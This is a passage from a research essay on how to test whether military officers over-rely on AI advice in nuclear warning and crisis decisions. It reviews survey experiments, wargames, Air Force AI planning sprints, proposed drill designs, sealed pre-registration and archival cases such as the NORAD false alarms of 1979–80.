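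*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a pre-registered experiment with more senior officers, run in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military draws its generals and admirals from this group. The study was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate descriptions whose features all vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate each feature's effect. Every officer rated nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied nine features, including the technology's precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and who regulated the technology.

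On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian casualties lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with partial human control. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, and international regulation raised it by about as much. Trust did not depend on which other countries had adopted the technology, even when these were China or Russia. This is modest evidence against the idea that officers will trust AI more because a rival is using it.

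These officers said what they would trust, but they never had to accept or reject advice. The descriptions mostly concerned battlefield technology, although the article is about strategic decisions. Lushenko expects the same attitudes to apply at both levels and suggests that anyone who disagrees rewrite the scenarios around deterrence or ending a war. He also cites Miron and colleagues, who found that senior British officers consider largely the same factors.

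Evidence from other armed forces is more limited. Earlier studies of Australian and Korean soldiers' attitudes to AI were mostly descriptive, according to the Modern War Institute. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre, based on experiments with decision-support tools, questions the assumption, shared by optimists and pessimists, that personnel will pay attention to such tools at all. Researchers can test this assumption by including a group with no adviser in a study.

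### Whether citizens can stand in for officials

Officers and officials are hard to recruit, so it matters whether ordinary citizens respond in the same way. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 comparisons from 26 studies that ran the same experiment on both elites and ordinary people. After correction for multiple tests, the effect of the treatment differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 comparisons (12%).

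That is encouraging, but two groups will also look alike if a treatment affects neither. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, checked for this. They removed 23 comparisons that they judged unsuitable, such as placebo treatments, and combined similar ones, which raised the share with a significant gap between elites and the public to 23%. Few of the treatments had clearly affected anyone. The gap was significant for 43% of the 28 treatments that significantly affected the public, and for 63% of the 30 that significantly affected elites.

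The last figure is probably too high. Elite samples are small, so only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance, and looking only at significant results favors overestimates. Guntermann and Lenz warn that the numbers are too small for strong conclusions. Even so, an effect found among citizens may not be equally large among officials.

Opinions on nuclear use differ more clearly. Logan's *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports parallel pre-registered experiments in which US military officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the American public. Citizens who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about the issue, answered more like the elites. Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* describes a study that also found substantial gaps. The centre's researchers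 have also compared German parliamentarians and citizens. The gap depends on the question, though. In a UMass Amherst survey, 83% of both the general public and people with military training said that another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legal.

These gaps are compatible with Kertzer's result, because he compared how much a treatment changed people's answers, not what their answers were without it. Suppose a false AI warning raised support for a nuclear launch from 50% to 60% among citizens and from 15% to 25% among officers. The effect would be ten points in both groups, even though support was 35 points lower among officers. Public samples are therefore better for testing whether an effect exists than for estimating how many officers would recommend a launch.

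Officers and citizens are harder to compare when officers' support for launching is close to zero. If 2% of officers and 40% of citizens would launch, and a false warning doubled both figures, support would rise by two percentage points among officers and 40 among citizens. Researchers should state in advance whether they will compare percentage points or ratios.

Citizens may also influence officials, but the experiment in *Atomic Responsiveness* found that public support swayed parliamentarians and officials less on retaliation than on nuclear first use. A leader who believes a false warning thinks he is retaliating, so public opinion would probably influence his decision less.

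### A protocol for several countries

The West Point study changed country and profession at the same time. To separate their effects, a study needs both officers and citizens in every country. In one possible design, teams in five nuclear-armed states register a single plan and collect their data in the same few weeks, so that a real crisis does not affect answers in only some of the countries.

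Participants watch for missile attacks on an invented state. They first practise until they reach a set level of accuracy, so that differences in skill cannot explain the results. In each round they use a set of indicators to judge whether an attack is under way. They then receive an assessment from either an AI or a human analyst and may change their answer. The assessment is wrong half the time. Participants get no feedback until the end, because a single visible error made Tao's participants cautious. Another group has no adviser.

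The primary outcome is how much more often people abandon a correct answer when the AI gives them a wrong assessment than when the analyst does. The registered plan should specify how small a difference would count against the over-reliance claim.

One translator puts the scenario into each language, and another, who has not seen the original, translates it back into English. This catches many errors, but not all. For example, the usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, also covers forcing an opponent to do something, but a translator would correctly turn it back into "deterrence". Local researchers can find such problems by asking a few people to explain the scenario in their own words. They also know which questions are likely to cause trouble, so they should help design the study as full partners.

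The analysis then has to separate real differences between countries from chance. In the table below, about 30% of people follow a wrong assessment, and each source provides half of the wrong assessments. In the third row, each officer is assumed to see two wrong assessments from each source, with a correlation of 0.3 between the same officer's answers.

| Sample in each country | Standard error in one country | Standard error of the average across five countries |
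|---|---|---|
| 1,000 citizens, one wrong assessment each | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 officers, one wrong assessment each | 9.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 100 officers, four wrong assessments each | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |

Even with 1,000 citizens per country, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest of five estimates almost seven points apart. A ranking of countries by their trust in AI could therefore be entirely noise. If S is the standard deviation of the country estimates and s the standard error within a country, the true spread between countries, τ, follows approximately from

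τ² = S² − s²

If S is 5 points and s is 2.9, τ is about 4 points. If S is no larger than s, the study has found no evidence that the countries differ. With only five countries, the estimate of τ is very uncertain, so the study will establish the average effect much better than any difference between countries.

A hundred officers per country would be enough to estimate that average if each judged several warnings. Citizens are easy to recruit on this scale. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (Herzog 2026) uses a survey of nuclear attitudes in 24 countries.

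### Research in China, Russia, India and Pakistan

Ordinary Russians and Chinese have already taken part in research on these subjects. Horowitz and Kahn hired commercial polling companies in both countries. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco asked a representative sample of Russians about nuclear use against NATO in a pre-registered experiment. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, support for such use had remained stable. Logan cites an online survey of Chinese views on nuclear weapons published in 2021 and a 1996 study of elite opinion on nuclear policy in India. None of the AI experiments described above included India or Pakistan.

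The first obstacle is getting permission. China requires foreign organisations to work through licensed Chinese survey firms and to get official approval for social surveys. Officials would be unlikely to approve questions about China's own launch procedures, but they might accept a task about an invented state. In Russia, it has been an offence since 2022 to "discredit" the armed forces, and Russians can be prosecuted for working with foreign organisations that the government has labelled undesirable. A foreign team has to consider the risk to its partners and respondents as well as its own access.

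People who fear the authorities may also censor themselves. The Russian figures could be stable because opinions didn't change or because respondents were consistently cautious. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem if nearly everyone gives the safest answer to both versions of a scenario.

A list experiment protects respondents better. Half of them see four harmless statements, the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, and everyone reports only how many they agree with. The difference between the two halves' average counts estimates how many people agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing who they are. If the standard deviation of people's counts is about 1, a list experiment needs roughly sixteen times as many respondents as a direct question to be equally precise.

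Tasks with a right answer largely avoid the problem, because deciding whether an aircraft is hostile, or whether an invented state is under attack, does not require anyone to express an opinion about the government. This is a strong reason to prefer such tasks to opinion questions in a study that includes authoritarian countries.

Serving officers are much harder to reach. Even the United States restricts research on its own personnel, and a Chinese or Pakistani officer who answered a foreign researcher's questions about nuclear warning could be accused of espionage. Military colleges in these countries could run the shared protocol themselves and publish only totals. Outsiders could not check the data, and a college might suppress an embarrassing result. If the college had publicly registered the study beforehand, outsiders would at least know that the results were missing.

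Retired officers are the most practical substitute for serving officers. They know how a watch floor works and can talk more freely, although secrecy laws still bind them. But they trained on older equipment, and those who volunteer may be unusually critical or loyal. Researchers could measure part of this bias by giving the same task to serving and retired officers in a country that allows both, such as Britain. To apply the difference to Russia or India, they would still have to assume that retirement changes officers in the same way everywhere.

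Researchers could run studies at unofficial dialogues, where former officials and academics from rival states discuss security. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, for example, began one on AI and national security in 2019. A meeting of 30 people is too small for a study, but a 20-minute exercise repeated at a dozen meetings could reach a few hundred. Participants may want to reassure or impress the other side, so organisers should collect answers anonymously before the discussion starts. People who attend are also probably more worried about escalation than colleagues who don't.

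## Government exercises with serving officers

A defence ministry, unlike a university, can order the officers who staff a warning centre to take part in a study, following their real procedures and using the software they would use in a crisis. It can also run recorded radar and satellite data through that software to find out in advance where the software fails. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as members of the public did, but outsiders can't find out whether watch officers with ten years' experience follow it even less often.

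### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the Pentagon ran Proud Prophet, a secret game about a war between NATO and the Soviet Union. Frank Jones describes it in *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. Several hundred people played around the clock for twelve days. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, made the final American decisions through stand-ins so the other players would not know they were involved. Thomas Schelling led the umpires.

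The game opened with a biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to establish that the Soviet Union was responsible, and then moved its forces into defensive positions. Soviet forces soon invaded. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. American planners had assumed that the Soviet side would accept a ceasefire after a limited strike, but it responded with nuclear weapons. The two sides explained their moves over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger eventually ordered an all-out nuclear attack, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

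According to Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, Weinberger and Vessey threw out many strategic concepts afterwards, including launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons. Few studies of any kind are credited with such an effect on the people in charge. The game's effect on policy is harder to establish, since official guidance thirty years later still required the Pentagon to keep the ability to launch while under attack.

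The game is also weak evidence about how the Soviet Union would have behaved. Americans played the Soviet team, using Soviet war plans as US experts understood them, so the team's refusal to stop reflected how American officials expected the Soviets to act. The Pentagon did not repeat the game with other players or umpires.

The Pentagon has declassified a report on Proud Prophet, but so much is blacked out that the findings and their consequences for policy are missing. Jones relies mainly on Bracken, the journalist William Langewiesche, and Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger. Outsiders can't check what the umpires told Weinberger before each decision, or whether other players drew a different lesson.

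A game's influence is a poor guide to its quality. In the 1960s, American officials played the Sigma games about Vietnam, which accurately predicted the domestic unrest the war would cause. Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, says that the games should have mattered but didn't.

### Battle managers with and without AI

The US Air Force has come closest to running a controlled government experiment on AI advice, although its exercises deal with conventional battle. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), officers who direct air operations spend two weeks in Las Vegas with software developers.

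The second sprint, in the summer of 2025, was about choosing the best weapon to destroy a given target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), developers watched crews work unaided and then built tools to help them. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality. The tools responded in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

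That comes to about 300 solutions per problem. At one minute each, a crew would need five hours to check them all, so in practice it would have to let the software choose which solutions to look at.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude gave a less enthusiastic account of the same sprint. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Subtle errors test the over-reliance claim better than obvious ones, because officers would reject an absurd plan whether it came from a person or an AI.

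The third sprint, in September 2025, added Canadian and British officers and harder problems, such as protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and only 48% were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme. The organisers deliberately gave officers problems outside their normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the briefing material so its software could read it.

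Comparing the best of several tools with typical human performance also makes the tools look better than they are. Suppose that seven tools each had a true success rate of 80%. If judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would be about 90% on average, through luck alone. Testing the top-scoring tool again on new problems would remove this advantage.

The published accounts don't indicate that the Air Force assigned crews to conditions at random or measured escalation, and they don't report how often officers accepted a bad plan. Trust in the tools rose during the third sprint. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who arrived sceptical, said her trust increased when she saw outputs that were "about 80% solutions". Greater trust is healthy if officers can find what is wrong or missing in the other 20%, but nobody has published a test of whether they can.

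In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools from the first three sprints in a larger experiment called MASH. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier (Henley 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The team had also had a week's practice, so the tool may not account for the whole gain. His remark is still relevant to the speed claim because the team used the time it saved to do more tasks, not to deliberate longer. A warning crew might instead deliberate longer, which an experiment could measure.

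*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports on a further sprint in September. According to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the sprint compared baseline runs with runs that used companies' tools, but the Air Force's account gives no figures. Ohlund wants future experiments to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would make them more like a real crisis.

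The Air Force could measure escalation in these sprints at little cost by having officers rate how dangerous an enemy would find each plan, without telling them whether a person or a machine wrote it. For example, a plan to destroy a radar might count as valid in a sprint and still be the riskiest option available, because the enemy also uses that radar to watch for nuclear missiles.

### Three games about AI in a crisis

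Three recent games dealt with crises between states, but a university institute and two non-governmental organisations ran them. Only one of the games used serving officers as its players.

In the National Security Institute's Arctic game, 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 countries faced a Russia run by ChatGPT. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. The attachés had thirty minutes per turn to agree on a response, and some said that the speed of the AI's replies kept them under constant pressure. The AI never made a nuclear threat, but its instructions penalised escalation, while the rules of Payne's games rewarded it. When the AI declared a safety zone under a maritime convention, the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones, but the attaché already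 had reason to doubt a claim made by the enemy.

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a simulation run by the European Leadership Network, a think tank in London. The players included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Each group played the same nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, and the second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks. In the third, players faced these again but were warned where bias might affect their decisions.

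Players tended to accept the AI's output when it agreed with them and disregard it when it didn't. If that is generally true, the same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, depending on what they already believe. Pogrebna and Paul report no figures, so the simulation is only a source of hypotheses. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so by the third round players knew the crisis better and may have been tired.

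The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, ran a tabletop exercise for the US State Department. Players advised the leader of one of four invented countries as AI took on a larger role in nuclear command, from merging data to choosing targets. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) found that players had more confidence in human sources than in AI ones, but did not measure the size of the gap. Some players wanted to leave the AI running during the crisis to see how well it performed, without relying on it. AI researchers were among the players and asked many of the probing questions. Wehsener and colleagues think that decision-makers with little technical knowledge would probably have behaved very differently.

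| Exercise | Comparison without AI | Was escalation measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Proud Prophet, 1983 | None; AI was not the subject | Yes, but in a single game |
| DASH sprints, 2025–26 | Yes, though no account mentions random assignment | Not reported |
| Arctic game, 2025 | None | Only through experts' opinions of the AI's moves |
| European Leadership Network simulation, 2026 | Yes, the same groups in an earlier round | Discussed by players, with no figures |
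| Institute for Security and Technology exercise, 2023 | None reported | Discussed by players, with no figures |

None of these exercises combined random assignment, a nuclear crisis and a numerical measure of escalation.

### Drills with the tool on or off

A government could combine them in a design like this hypothetical one. Forty crews from missile-warning centres each complete 24 drills during a year of normal training. The researchers pair crews of similar experience and give both crews in a pair the same drills. For each drill, the researchers randomly choose which crew in the pair has the AI tool switched on, but every crew has it on for half the drills of each kind.

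The tool's advice is genuine. Engineers run recorded and simulated sensor data through it beforehand and select cases where they already know its answer.

| What the sensors have picked up | The tool's answer | Drills |
|---|---|---|
| Something harmless | Attack | 8 |
| Something harmless | No attack | 8 |
| A simulated attack | Attack | 6 |
| A simulated attack | No attack | 2 |

The primary outcome is the share of false alarms that crews report to their superiors as genuine in the eight drills where the tool mistakes something harmless for an attack. If crews report 20% of these false alarms without the tool and 35% with it, and the effect varies by about ten points from crew to crew, a study of forty crews would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A single centre that operates around the clock may have only five or six crews. With six crews, the study could reliably detect only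 a rise of about 45 points, so it would need several centres or several years.

One crew in each pair works without the tool, so the researchers can see how officers tend to judge each alarm without advice. They can then test Pogrebna and Paul's observation by checking whether wrong advice does more harm when it matches what unaided officers suspect. Secondary outcomes include how many minutes the crew takes to report and whether it first checks with another sensor station. In a second year, the same advice could come from a human analyst.

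The simulated attacks matter because a crew could avoid every false alarm by never reporting anything. Psychologists separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say yes. Let H be the share of real attacks that crews report and F the share of false alarms they report, and let z convert a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

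A higher d′ means that crews are better at telling attacks from false alarms, and a lower c means that they report an attack more readily. Suppose that crews report 90% of attacks and 20% of false alarms without the tool, and 97% and 30% with it. Then d′ rises from 2.1 to 2.4, while c falls from −0.2 to −0.7. Crews with the tool are better at telling the two apart, but they also report 50% more false alarms. Because nuclear attacks almost never happen, the extra false alarms could easily matter more than the improvement in judgment.

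Crews would expect attacks more than they would on a normal shift, because a third of the drills contain one and no real watch officer has ever seen a nuclear attack. The tool is also wrong in ten of the 24 drills, an error rate no air force would tolerate in real warning software. To keep crews from noticing how often it fails, the researchers could have them use it in ordinary training between drills and could withhold the right answers until the end of the year. As in a survey experiment, the difference between conditions would be a better guide than the percentages themselves.

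Drills must also run on separate equipment. In November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live American warning displays and set off a real alert. But crews working on separate equipment know that the attack is not real.

A similar study with planning officers could test whether options suggested by an AI lead them to recommend more escalatory actions, which drills about warnings can't show. Teams of officers would work through a series of crises with an AI adviser switched on or off. The primary outcome would be where their recommended action falls on a list of actions that the researchers had ranked by escalation in advance.

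### How outsiders could check a secret study

A secret study can still have a public pre-registration. The researchers write their full plan, add a long random string and run the file through a hash function, a program that turns any document into a short code. They publish only the code. Changing even one comma in the plan would produce a different code, so reviewers with security clearance can later confirm that nobody has altered the plan. The random string prevents outsiders from checking guesses about the plan against the code.

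Sealing plans would not by itself stop a team from sealing twenty and later revealing only the one that fits its results. A public register should therefore allow only one plan per study and list studies that never reported results.

The reviewers could come from bodies that already do classified work for the US government, such as the JASON group of academic scientists or the National Academies. They would check the random assignment, how many crews dropped out, and whether the public figures match the classified data. Someone other than the sponsor should choose the reviewers, and the sponsor should appoint them before anyone knows the results.

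In the public version, the researchers could give only a few numbers and leave out the scenarios, the sensors and the tool's weak points. For example, they could report that the tool raised the rate of false reports of attack by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 25. They could also give the rate without the tool as a broad range, such as "under a quarter", to put the rise in proportion.

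An unclassified version of the study would give outsiders more evidence to use. The same crews would complete a second set of drills about an invented country, with invented sensors and a public scenario. If the effects in the two versions were similar, universities and other governments could use the public version with more confidence. If the effects differed, the size of the difference would indicate how far public experiments can mislead. With forty crews, however, the estimated difference would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so the comparison could rule out only large differences.

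The DASH sprints already resemble the public half of a paired public and classified test, because they take place at an unclassified site with stand-in data. The Air Force plans to move successful tools to classified networks, and repeating the same comparison there would provide the classified half.

### Why a government might refuse

Secrecy delays this kind of research more than it prevents it. Getting new software approved for classified networks can take months, according to Breaking Defense, which is why the third sprint used unclassified approximations. Approval also fixes the software at one version. This helps the experiment by keeping the tools the same throughout, whereas developers in Las Vegas were changing theirs as the crews practised, but it also means the results apply to an ageing model. After each update, a centre could repeat a short set of the drills and run the full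 study again only if crews responded differently.

American rules on human research also protect soldiers. Superiors may not press subordinates to volunteer, classified studies need additional high-level approval, and surveys that cover more than one service need a separate licence. A commander could avoid many of these requirements by classifying the exercises as training, because federal rules do not count authorised defence operations as research. But that exemption is poorly suited to a study designed to produce general findings for publication. Applying for approval at the start takes longer but reduces the risk that a later dispute over it makes the data unusable.

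Officers may fear that mistakes in an exercise will hurt their careers. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that dozens of nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been involved in cheating on proficiency tests. The Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, blamed a culture in which officers believed they needed perfect scores for promotion. Officers with that belief would treat an experiment as another exam. An outside team should hold the data under code numbers, and commanders should see only averages across many crews. However, an officer who knows that a mistake has no consequences may take less care than on a real watch.

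The most serious objection to such a study is that it could weaken deterrence. If it found that AI errors easily mislead American crews, an enemy might try to feed the software false data, or doubt that the United States could tell a real attack from a false one. That is a good reason to keep the details secret and fix the problem before publishing anything, but not to abandon the study, because the weakness exists whether or not anyone measures it. The Pentagon already announces failed missile-defence tests, although enemies can learn about its weaknesses from those too.

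If a government published only reassuring results, observers would soon infer that any unpublished results were worrying. The best protection against this is to agree before the exercises begin on what the government will publish and when, whatever the outcome.

The sponsor's control of the findings is a problem even in unclassified work. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's measured remarks about the second sprint with a press release from a few days earlier, in which a colonel said the sprint "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". After MASH, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was "ongoing", but he was already reporting much faster decisions.

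The findings of a secret exercise can stay hidden for decades. In 2002 the Pentagon spent $250 million on an exercise called Millennium Challenge. The retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, who played the enemy, used commercial ships and other unconventional means to defeat an American fleet in ten minutes. According to Just Security, he then wrote a 21-page classified critique and received no response. The National Security Archive (2024) announced the release of the official report 22 years after the exercise.

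The usual remedy is to separate the people who test a system from the people who want to buy it. Since the 1980s the Pentagon has had an independent office for operational testing that reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. That office would be well suited to run these exercises, although the department cut the office's staff by about half in 2025.

### What Congress has required

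Congress has paid more attention to who makes nuclear decisions than to testing the advice that informs them. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 declares that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It also upholds the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The section requires no testing, so a crew that believed every false warning from an AI tool could still comply, as long as people passed the warnings on.

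Section 1533 of the act for fiscal 2026 comes closer to a testing requirement. It requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models across the department. Such a framework could be used to measure how often a model is wrong, but not how often officers follow its wrong answers. Neither section requires an experiment with warning or planning crews.

In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2022, Congress required an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. A similar provision could require that, before any new AI tool enters service in a warning centre, crews complete drills with and without it and an independent body report how the results differed to the armed services committees. Those committees already receive classified reports, so the requirement would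 work even if the Pentagon published nothing.

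## Archives on past decisions to automate nuclear warning

From the 1950s onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly made decisions about automating nuclear warning, and some of the records are now public. These records could help show why a government would install an automated system and what safeguards it would add. Experiments and exercises can't show this, because they only test how people respond to a system that is already in place.

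The decision to automate is a better unit of study than the near miss. In such a decision, an official body considers giving a machine a task in nuclear warning or launch and accepts or rejects the idea. Most writing on the subject starts from a near miss, such as the 1983 incident in which Stanislav Petrov judged a Soviet missile warning to be false. Near misses are a poor sample because people hear of them when something has gone wrong and someone has disclosed it. That leaves out machines that worked without incident for thirty years and machines that a ministry refused to buy. For each decision, researchers ask what drove it, which human checks the state added or removed, and how operators used the machine afterwards. They also need the rejected proposals. If every accepted proposal cites a shortage of time, that is little evidence that time pressure led to acceptance until someone has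 checked whether the rejected ones cited it as well.

### Comparing countries and comparing theories

John Borrie compared American and Soviet choices in a chapter of *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2019). Both countries automated much of the work of detecting missiles and transmitting orders, but until the 1980s both seemed reluctant to let machines judge whether an attack was real or decide how to respond. Both had rockets that could broadcast launch orders if other communications failed, but only the Soviet Union then made its rockets part of a semi-automatic system for retaliation. Technology alone can't explain that difference, because both sides had the rockets. Borrie points to the Soviet fear of losing the leadership in a first strike and the American fear of an accident. The two countries also differed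 in their satellites, radar coverage and military organisation, so a single comparison can't establish which difference mattered.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, compared three theories about accidents. In the first, accidents are unavoidable in complex systems that leave little time to intervene. In the second, a well-trained organisation with a strong safety culture can prevent them. In the third, which is Ding's own, many accidents begin years earlier, when contractors design software with too little input from the people who will use it. He set out what each theory predicts about who made the crucial decisions, when they made them and whether anyone knew of the hazard, then checked the predictions against four American cases.

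In one case, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but it was climbing. Their display showed its altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the developer, RCA, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. He recalled that the Navy discussed the software specification with RCA in a single meeting that lasted a few hours. The 153-page official investigation never mentions RCA, so a historian who relied on it would find only the crew's mistakes.

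Ding also used a report on the ship's combat system that Congress's auditors published three weeks after the disaster. They had finished their interviews months before the disaster, so hindsight could not have shaped what people told them about weak testing. Archival researchers should look first for evidence like this, gathered before anyone knew the outcome.

Three of Ding's four cases are accidents, and the fourth is a success, the software that scheduled the 2021 airlift from Kabul. The cases can show that poor design contributed to particular disasters, but not how often similarly designed systems fail. All four are American and non-nuclear. Ding chose American cases partly because he had access to the archives and the people involved.

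### The American missile-warning computers

The best-documented nuclear case is the 427M, the computer system that processed missile warnings for the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, traces its history. NORAD began planning the system in 1966. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff directed NORAD to use the standard computers they were buying for military command posts worldwide, which were not designed for real-time work. NORAD objected unsuccessfully to one part of the system, and had to postpone 49 requirements for missile warning because the machines lacked capacity. Eight contractors worked under four Air Force offices, only one of which was at NORAD.

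The government made two separate decisions. It decided to use computers because people could not combine data from satellites and radars around the world in the few minutes available, and it chose these particular computers to standardise. Someone who coded the 427M as a single decision would probably record "time pressure" as the reason and miss the second decision, which made the system worse.

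The simulated attack that set off a real alert in November 1979 appeared on this system's displays. On 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The same thing happened three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Investigators blamed the false alarms on a 46-cent chip that had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

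Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they explain that duty officers dismissed the June warnings within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

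The official changes included better machines and more human checks. NORAD changed the format of its line tests, added software to catch errors in outgoing messages and installed a display that let its staff see what it was sending, which they could not do before. It also opened a separate $16 million test site so that engineers no longer tested software on the live system. NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer was to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The Joint Chiefs ordered forces not to move on a computer-generated warning until the sensors confirmed it.

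GAO concluded that the acquisition process had nothing to do with the false alerts, but it meant the laws and regulations for buying government computers. Ding means the whole path from first specification to finished system, so the two don't necessarily conflict. A line test that looks like an attack and is sent by people who can't see it is a design fault of the kind he describes. His theory would gain real support if NORAD's officers had complained about the arrangement before 1980 and developers had ignored them. The published inquiries don't establish whether this happened, but the contractors' correspondence might.

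Hart and Goldwater also report how often officers passed warnings on. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have been threats to North America. By the senators' count, only four alarms reached the next level of conference, which brings in more senior commanders, while GAO lists five. None reached the level that includes the president. These figures are the nearest public equivalent to a warning centre's logs. They show that officers stopped false warnings, but not that they would have recognised a real one. Hart and Goldwater doubted whether controllers could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. NORAD kept no record of false data from its own computers before June 1980, and its spokesmen guessed that the computers produced such data two or three times a year.

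### When the documents disagree

Documents written at the time are not always reliable. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a set of White House papers by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Jimmy Carter that officers had identified the November alarm as false in under six minutes and that such an incident could not recur. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has since reported that eight minutes after the alarm, NORAD concluded an attack was under way. After further false alarms in 1980, Brown told Carter to expect more. Brown had reason to stress what had gone right in 1979, because he was explaining his own department's failure.

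Press reports blamed the false alarm of November 1979 on someone loading the wrong tape, and historians still repeat the story. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was running test software that somehow reached the live display, and its commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. By this account, the alarm resulted from the system's design rather than one person's mistake.

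Memories can also be wrong. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles, and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, while Borrie dates it to June 1980 and gives the first figure as 220. June seems more likely because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and a chip that turns zeros into twos could easily produce 220 or 2,200.

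Officials have also disagreed about how dangerous the same alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. In testimony to Congress in 1985, GAO said American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". A coding scheme should therefore record what people did, such as starting engines or launching aircraft, and leave out how dangerous anyone thought the alarm was.

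### Perimeter

The Soviet Union brought its semi-automatic retaliation system, usually called Perimeter or Dead Hand, into service in 1985. Borrie uses "Perimeter" only for the rockets that broadcast launch orders and "Dead Hand" for the wider system, though another chapter in the same book uses the names differently.

In his account, the leadership would first issue a preliminary command in a crisis. The system would then check seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them and communications with the leadership had failed, it would transfer launch authority to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire the rockets, which would transmit orders to silos, submarines and bombers.

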